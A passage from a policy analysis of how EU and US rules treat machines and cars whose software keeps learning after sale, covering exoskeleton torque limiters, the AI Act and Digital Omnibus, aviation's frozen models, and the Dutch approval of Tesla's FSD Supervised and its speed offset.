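The exoskeleton's comfort layer learns but performs no safety function, which is left to a limiter that doesn't learn. The exoskeleton therefore falls outside Annex I, and its maker can assess it without a notified body.

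The maker could replace the fixed limiter with one that learns how much torque each worker's body can tolerate. If the limiter keeps learning in use, it belongs in Part A on either reading, but if the maker trains it once and freezes it, its classification depends on which reading is correct. Even if the learned limiter is certified, the design requirements still rule out hazardous changes. The simplest way to meet them is to let the limiter lower the torque limit for a tired or injured worker but never raise it above a fixed 30 N·m.

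If the same machine helps patients relearn to walk, the Medical Device Regulation governs it, and a notified body for medical devices assesses it regardless of which part of the machine learns. The Machinery Regulation does not apply to risks covered by more specific EU law. However, the Medical Device Regulation requires makers to meet the safety requirements of machinery law where those are more specific than its own. The ban on hazardous learned changes could therefore apply to a medical exoskeleton too.

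| Device | Who assesses it | How the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Factory exoskeleton, learned comfort layer, fixed limiter | The maker | Not through its status as machinery |
| Factory exoskeleton, limiter that keeps learning | A notified body, for the limiter | Through machinery law, by August 2028 |
| Factory exoskeleton, limiter trained and then frozen | Disputed | Depends on the dispute |
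| Medical exoskeleton | A notified body for medical devices | Directly from August 2028, if a failure of the AI could endanger the patient |

### Do the rules reward keeping learning out of the safety function?

With a fixed limiter, the maker of a factory exoskeleton avoids the cost of a notified body and the wait for one. The wait could be long, since the Danish Technological Institute describes itself as one of the few organisations in Europe approved for this work. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) also mentions a possible shortage of notified bodies.

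The maker decides what to call a safety function, and nobody outside the company has to check that decision before sale. Suppose a wearable robot's fixed torque limiter allows 60 N·m, but anything above 30 can injure the wearer. If the wearer is safe only because the learned comfort layer usually stays below 25, that layer is performing a safety function without having been assessed for it. A reviewer can test for this by assuming that the comfort layer always sends the worst command it can. If the machine is still safe, the learned software is outside the safety function.

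That test has to include commands that are too weak. A limiter that only caps torque won't stop the comfort layer from cutting support halfway through a lift, which could strain the worker's back. The fixed layer also needs to limit how quickly support can fall.

The narrow reading would give makers an incentive to freeze a learned safety function before sale. The broad reading removes that incentive, since the maker needs a notified body whether or not the function is frozen. This is a drawback, because a frozen model is easier to test and cannot drift.

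The rules could also discourage useful learned safety functions. For example, a trained vision system might recognise a child in a robot's path, which a fixed force limit can't do. Outside assessment of such functions seems justified, as long as it is available at a reasonable price.

### The AI Act's rules on continued learning

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes up three problems that arise when a high-risk system keeps learning after sale.

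The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider didn't plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Machinery Regulation defines the term more narrowly, as an unplanned change that creates or increases a risk and requires new guards, protective devices or structural measures. A factory that disabled the 30 N·m limiter and then had to add other protective devices could therefore take on the manufacturer's legal duties. A worker's planned drift from 10 to 20 N·m would not be a substantial modification under either law.

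The AI Act also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed at the start and described in the technical documentation. This exemption resembles the US predetermined change control plan. The Act doesn't prescribe how precise the description must be. An assessor can test a range of 5 to 25 N·m with a weekly step cap, but a description such as "the software adapts to the user" sets almost no limits to test.

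The third problem is feedback loops, in which a system's possibly biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. Suppose the exoskeleton adds 2 N·m of help and the worker responds by doing less. If the software treats half of each increase as a need for more help, it adds another 1 N·m, then 0.5, and so on, for a total rise of 4 N·m. At 90%, the total rise is 20 N·m. That would take the torque from 10 N·m to 30, but the comfort layer's range stops it at 25. It isn't clear that the Act's word "biased" covers a loop like this, in which every reading is accurate.

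### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, it moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

It also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, so the high-risk requirements no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation through secondary legislation called delegated acts. These must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP describes the change as reorganising the duties rather than dropping them, but says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

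The Omnibus requires the delegated acts to reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including the feedback-loop rule, and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. It doesn't list the article that exempts changes determined in advance, so makers of learning machines will have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own definition, which excludes changes the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

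Unless the Commission acts early, the Machinery Regulation will apply without these additions for about 18 months. In the meantime, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery requirements on high-risk AI. IBF Solutions reports that the first of these, EN 18286:2026, was cited in October. It covers quality management, so it doesn't specify how to limit the force a machine learns to apply.

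Medical devices stay in Section A, so the AI Act will apply directly to a medical exoskeleton with high-risk AI. The Omnibus redefines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people or property. Software that only adds convenience, such as a comfort layer, would therefore still qualify if its failure could make a patient fall. If a fixed layer makes every failure of the comfort layer harmless, the maker can argue that the comfort layer is not a safety component.

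Notified bodies must already approve certain changes to the highest-risk medical devices. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* reports that joint guidance from two EU advisory bodies would exempt changes the maker determined in advance. The law firm welcomes this but warns that notified bodies tend to be strict.

The postponement also comes with a grace period. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A medical exoskeleton first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years under the old rules. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether learning in use can count as a design change. A maker would probably argue that the design hasn't changed if the learning rule and its limits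 stay the same.

### Why aviation freezes its models

Aviation regulators have so far not allowed systems to keep learning in flight. The machine learning guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in 2024 covers only models whose training ends before approval. EASA is concerned that assurance becomes very difficult when software keeps changing, and that existing certification processes don't suit such software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its 2024 roadmap, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A developer can show that a learned system is safe before approval, but a learning one would need assurance throughout its service life. Neither document includes a way to approve a system that keeps learning in flight.

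This is partly because every aircraft has to match an approved design, and two aircraft that learned from different flights would no longer match it or each other.

Aviation also has an old example of adaptation going wrong. The X-15, an experimental US rocket plane, had a controller that adjusted how strongly it responded to errors. During a 1967 flight, the controller began to oscillate as the plane fell back into denser air, and the oscillation kept it from correcting itself by reducing its response. The plane broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

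The Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account in future aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include the rule on feedback loops, but taking them into account wouldn't by itself permit learning in flight.

A maker of exoskeletons could copy aviation by collecting data in use, retraining the software and releasing a new version after tests. This would prevent drift between releases but give up most of the benefit of adapting to each wearer. Aviation loses less by freezing its models, since an airliner has little need to adapt to its pilot's preferences. For a device that depends on personal fit, a fixed safety function around a comfort layer that keeps learning is a better compromise.

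### What a fixed monitor has to do

Functional-safety standards cover the parts of a machine that must work correctly to keep people safe. Locherer and colleagues report that three early documents on AI and safety (UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469) call for an assurance argument, which breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can describe good practice but can't impose requirements. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that can't affect one because of segregation and other controls. The exoskeleton's maker would have to show that its comfort layer is in the second group.

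The fixed monitor is simple, but it still has to meet the ordinary standards for safety controls, such as ISO 13849, which grades them by how rarely they fail dangerously. Performance level d, the second highest, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If 1,000 workers each wear an exoskeleton for eight hours a day, 220 days a year, the fleet runs for 1.76 million hours a year. At that level, its limiters could fail dangerously up to once or twice a year.

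The monitor also has to be independent of what it monitors. If the comfort layer and the limiter share a torque sensor that reads 20% low, the limiter will allow 37.5 N·m while measuring 30. A second sensor lets the limiter detect that the two readings differ and respond.

The limiter's trip point must also allow for its reaction time. If the motor can raise its torque by 200 N·m per second and the limiter takes 20 milliseconds to act, the torque can overshoot by 4 N·m. A limiter that must never let more than 30 N·m through therefore has to trip at 26 N·m, just above the top of the comfort range. The maker could also slow the motor's response, which would leave more room between the comfort range and the trip point.

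ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes how to use complex software that engineers can't fully verify. A monitor checks the software's behaviour and switches control to a simpler, trusted function before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. The switch has to happen early enough for the simpler function to recover the aircraft. In an exoskeleton, the trusted function might hold support steady until the worker has put the load down.

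Locherer and colleagues also recommend safety performance indicators, which show whether the claims in the assurance argument still hold in service. For the exoskeleton, one claim might be that the limiter intervenes in fewer than one lift in 10,000. At that rate, a failed limiter would probably harm nobody before the next routine test found the fault. If preference-driven drift in the comfort layer means the limiter has to intervene in half of all lifts, its next failure will almost certainly affect a wearer, even though the limiter is as reliable as it was at certification.

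## Approving and recalling cars that change after sale

In the European Union, cars need type approval before sale instead of certification under the Machinery Regulation. In the United States, makers certify their own cars and the regulator checks afterwards. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, drew this contrast in April 2026 when it explained why it had approved Tesla's FSD Supervised. Both systems must now handle cars that change after sale because the maker sends new software or the car learns.

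### What triggers a check

UN Regulation 171 defines a vehicle type as a group of vehicles that don't differ in essential aspects, such as the characteristics and design of the driver-assistance system. The maker must notify the approval authority of every modification to the type under this regulation. If the authority expects no appreciable harm, it can revise the documents. Otherwise it can extend the approval, with or without further tests, or decide the car needs a new approval.

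A second rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates. A maker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it can manage updates safely. Before releasing an update, it must assess and record whether the new software affects an approved system or adds functions the car lacked at approval. Regulation 171 makes compliance with these rules a condition of approval. It also requires an identification number, the R171SWIN, that links a car's software to its approval. The maker changes the number when new software leads to an extended or new approval, so an inspector can tell which approved version a car has.

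In the United States, a maker needs no approval to send out a software update, even one that makes its cars drive more assertively. Makers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, none of which limits how fast or how closely a driver-assistance system may drive. Tesla could therefore send American drivers an update like the one GoAuto (2026) describes, which increased the differences between the speed profiles. If a maker determines that its cars have a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA within five working days and offer a free remedy. An over-the-air fix for a defect, such as the one that ended Tesla's rolling stop, counts as a recall.

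| Change after sale | Under the UN rules | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The driver picks another setting | No check | No check |
| The car learns a shorter gap for one driver | Probably no check | No check |
| A server sends one car a newly learned table | Unclear: it may be a software update | No check |
| The maker narrows the range of a setting | The authority decides whether the approval must change | No check, unless the change fixes a safety defect |
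| The maker adds a new kind of manoeuvre | Extension or new approval | No check in advance; recall if it proves to be a defect |

### Does a learned setting change the approved type?

Suppose two identical cars leave the factory set to follow at a time gap of 2.0 s. A year later, one still follows at 2.0 s and the other has learned to follow at 1.1 s. They have the same learning rule and limits, so their design is the same. Drivers of the same approved type of car already choose different speeds and gaps, and this does not make their cars different types. On this reading, the approval covers every value the software can reach, and the authority should have considered the most dangerous ones before granting it.

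The opposite reading relies on the word "characteristics". How closely a car follows is arguably a characteristic of the system, and here the software changed it without the driver explicitly choosing the change. But if 40,000 cars each adjusted one setting a day, the maker would have to send the authority 1.2 million notices a month. Only the first reading is workable, though the regulation doesn't state it explicitly.

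The two cars would show the same software number (R171SWIN). Regulation 156 counts digital data as software, which would include a learned table of following distances. But it defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters, and a car that edits its own table receives no package.

The answer may differ if the learning happens outside the car. In the system that Zhao and colleagues built, a server calculates the driver's table and refines it after each trip. Sending the new table to the car looks much more like an update, although the driver gets the same following gap either way. A maker could also pool corrections from all its drivers and shorten the default gap for everyone, which would be an ordinary change by the maker.

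The provisions on vehicle type, software identification and modification don't mention learning in use, so each approval authority has to decide for itself how to treat it. A maker can reduce the uncertainty by describing the learning rule, the hard limits and the caps in its approval documents, so that changing any of these later would clearly change what the authority approved.

### How the Netherlands approved FSD Supervised

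RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved version 2026.3.6 of Tesla's FSD Supervised software on 10 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). Parts of the system conflict with Regulation 171, so the approval relies on Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, an exemption for new technology. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, says the applicant must show that the system provides at least the same level of safety as the existing rules. The approval is provisional, and other EU countries can recognise it or wait for a vote on EU-wide authorisation.

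Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's published evidence, lists five requested exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres by itself, one on highways and the other on all other roads, without asking the driver to hold the wheel, provided it can monitor the driver visually. A third would let manoeuvres start whatever the driver's detected state, and a fourth would allow harder cornering. The fifth would let the car exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to suit the surrounding traffic, so its speed would depend partly on other drivers.

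RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate on 16 June, describes more than 1,000 test runs that RDW carried out itself. The tests took over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, during an assessment that lasted more than 18 months. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km driven with the system in Europe, and compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that didn't. Its data experts separately reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

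In April, RDW called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems. In June, it called the system "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test.

For now, RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. RDW said in June that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval without any relevant incidents, a term it doesn't define. That is about 600 km per car, too little for owners' habits to settle. By the rule of three, the record is also compatible with a rate as high as one incident every 8 million km. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion km, so even an ordinary fleet would probably have had no deaths over this distance.

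### The speed offset

The European version of Tesla's FSD apparently has no Mad Max or other speed profiles. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* describes "Max Speed" and "Max Speed Offset" settings instead. At first, drivers could set an offset of up to 50% of the detected limit, which allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. A car has more than twice as much kinetic energy at 45 km/h as at 30 km/h.

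Traficom points out that the car doesn't hold the higher speed constantly, as cruise control would, because it keeps adapting to the situation. The agency relays arguments for the offset based on misread limits and the flow of traffic, much the same as those carmakers made about Regulation 171. But it adds that the offset allows intentional speeding, and that speeding is already very common in Finland.

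Regulation 171 bans default speed offsets, and Tesla's summary of its exemption requests doesn't mention an offset set by the driver. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on EU countries to reject the offset. Electrek's *Sweden tells EU to reject Tesla 'FSD' unless speeding is removed* reports that the Swedish transport authority had recommended a vote against the whole system on 30 April unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed posted limits. Germany offered its support if Tesla renamed the system and capped the offset at 10%.

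Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that on 3 November RDW approved a set of changes Tesla had requested, including a 10% cap on the speed offset. 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) adds that the offset now returns to zero every time the car starts, other speed functions are off by default, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. San Vicente (2026), in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*, also lists a requirement to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h.

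The reset matters more for drift than the lower cap does. It works like leakage at full strength. The car starts each trip from the approved value, whatever the driver chose on the last one, so nothing can build up from one trip to the next. Within a trip, however, the offset still seems to apply to each new limit, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on default offsets.

RDW decided that these changes didn't require it to amend the approval, because they wouldn't make the car drive worse and the original conditions still applied. An authority can therefore reasonably treat even a fivefold cut in the range of a user's setting as compatible with the existing approval. Regulation 171 has no separate rule for changes that increase risk, but a maker that wanted to go from 10% back to 50% would have a much weaker case.

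### The EU vote

Latvia became the tenth EU country to approve Tesla's driver assistance system in October, and Finland followed in November (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*). After Italy endorsed it, Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ*, put the count at 12 of the 27 member states. EU-wide authorisation requires the support of at least 15 member states that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

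If the EU refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later under Article 39. If the EU authorises the system, it must also adapt its general rules. Traficom expects that to take about two years. Other makers could then use the same technology, so the limits that countries accept for Tesla's speed setting may end up applying to all makers.

### What critics say about the evidence

Outsiders can't check the full safety file. RDW says the file contains commercially sensitive information, and Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Tesla asked to keep it sealed. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) urged the European Commission to make the remaining decisions openly. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports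 that emails obtained by Reuters show Tesla pressing RDW to scale back its review and objecting to a €365,000 bill. The emails don't prove that RDW gave way, but outsiders can't verify that it didn't while the file is sealed.

Tesla's published evidence only partly fills the gap. Tesla reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Those figures come from North America, and RDW warns that the American and European versions aren't comparable. Tesla also acknowledges that it couldn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Drivers may turn the system on mostly where driving is easy.

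In Europe, Tesla's engineering fleet drove about 793,000 miles (1.28 million km) without a collision that the company attributes to the system. Company drivers have little reason to choose a speed offset the way an owner in a hurry would, so these trips are weak evidence of how owners will use it.

To support the speed exemption, Tesla sampled 708 occasions in Europe when the car exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. This is decent evidence that the car follows the traffic, but not that the traffic's speed was safe. As more cars carry the system, they will increasingly match each other's speed.

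### What each regulator can see

Under Regulation 171, the maker must notify the authority of any crash it learns of that sets off an airbag or causes an injury needing medical help, if the system was on at the time or in the previous 5 seconds. The maker's periodic report must include the distance driven, system failures, the number of times the car had to respond to an unavailable driver, and the percentage of distance driven with a driver-set speed above the detected limit.

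That percentage is the closest these rules come to measuring how user preferences change a car's behavior over time. But a driver who sets 51 km/h in a 50 km/h zone counts the same as one who sets 75, and the report doesn't have to include following distance. A margin that the software learned might not count, because the driver didn't set it.

The authority can fix this without new legislation because the regulation lets it agree with the maker on additional information. For a learned following gap, it should ask for the share of cars near the hard limit as well as the average. If the gap fell from 1.8 to 0.9 s for one driver in twenty, the fleet's average would fall by only 0.045 s.

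NHTSA relies on its Standing General Order, which requires makers to report certain crashes if a driver-assistance system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. This window is six times as long as the UN one, so it covers crashes in which the driver took back control ten seconds earlier. The reporting form has fields for the posted speed limit, the car's speed and the software version, but none for the speed profile or following gap the driver had chosen.

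In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal criticise the order. Makers don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive, so a rise from 100 to 150 crashes could mean worse driving or just 50% more use. They also don't have to report traffic violations or near misses, and the senators say that Tesla regularly redacts crash details. In a May 2026 notice, NHTSA described the order as an early warning of defects, not a tool for comparing companies. The senators asked NHTSA to collect mileage, road type and incidents without a crash, but they didn't ask for drivers' settings.

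Once NHTSA opens an investigation, it can demand far more, including logs of those settings. But somebody must first suspect a defect, and the answers take time. For FSD's traffic violations, Tesla's final deadline for crash-by-crash answers was six months after the investigation opened.

### China's rules on updates

China combines approval before sale with recalls. Carmakers must file software updates with the industry ministry before sending them, and a notice in February 2025 tightened the rules for driver assistance. The market regulator treats an update that fixes a safety defect as a recall. These duties apply to updates that the maker sends, so they appear to leave the same gap for settings that a car learns by itself.

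A Chinese recall also shows that too little choice can be a defect. In May 2023 the market regulator announced that Tesla would update about 1.1 million cars, partly because drivers couldn't choose how strongly the car slowed when they released the accelerator. The regulator thought this could make drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. The update added that choice and a warning when a driver presses the accelerator hard for a long time.

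### Which system would catch drift sooner?

Neither system quickly corrected Tesla's settings. American drivers could use the rolling stop for 15 months, although the over-the-air remedy was due within weeks of Tesla's decision to recall the feature. In Europe, the 50% offset remained for almost seven months after the approval, despite a written ban on default offsets and a Swedish objection within three weeks. Germany could make its vote depend on a lower cap, which probably did more than the ban to correct the setting. After an EU-wide authorisation, member states could no longer use that vote to bargain.

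The American system is more open once something has gone wrong, because NHTSA publishes recall reports and many of its letters to manufacturers. In Europe, the committee that will vote on Tesla's system discusses it in confidence, although Traficom has helpfully made its own doubts public.

Type approval has better tools than defect investigation for detecting drift spread over many drivers, though authorities don't yet use them fully. A defect investigation usually begins with crashes or complaints, and few drivers complain about a car that behaves as they prefer. An approval authority can examine the learning rule before sale and ask for monthly figures on how learned settings have changed. RDW's monthly reports would do this if they included the spread of each learned setting, and publishing that spread would let others check it too.

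When either regulator acts, the update should also reset a learned gap to its approved value or enforce a longer minimum gap, because slowing the learning would not undo the drift that has already occurred.
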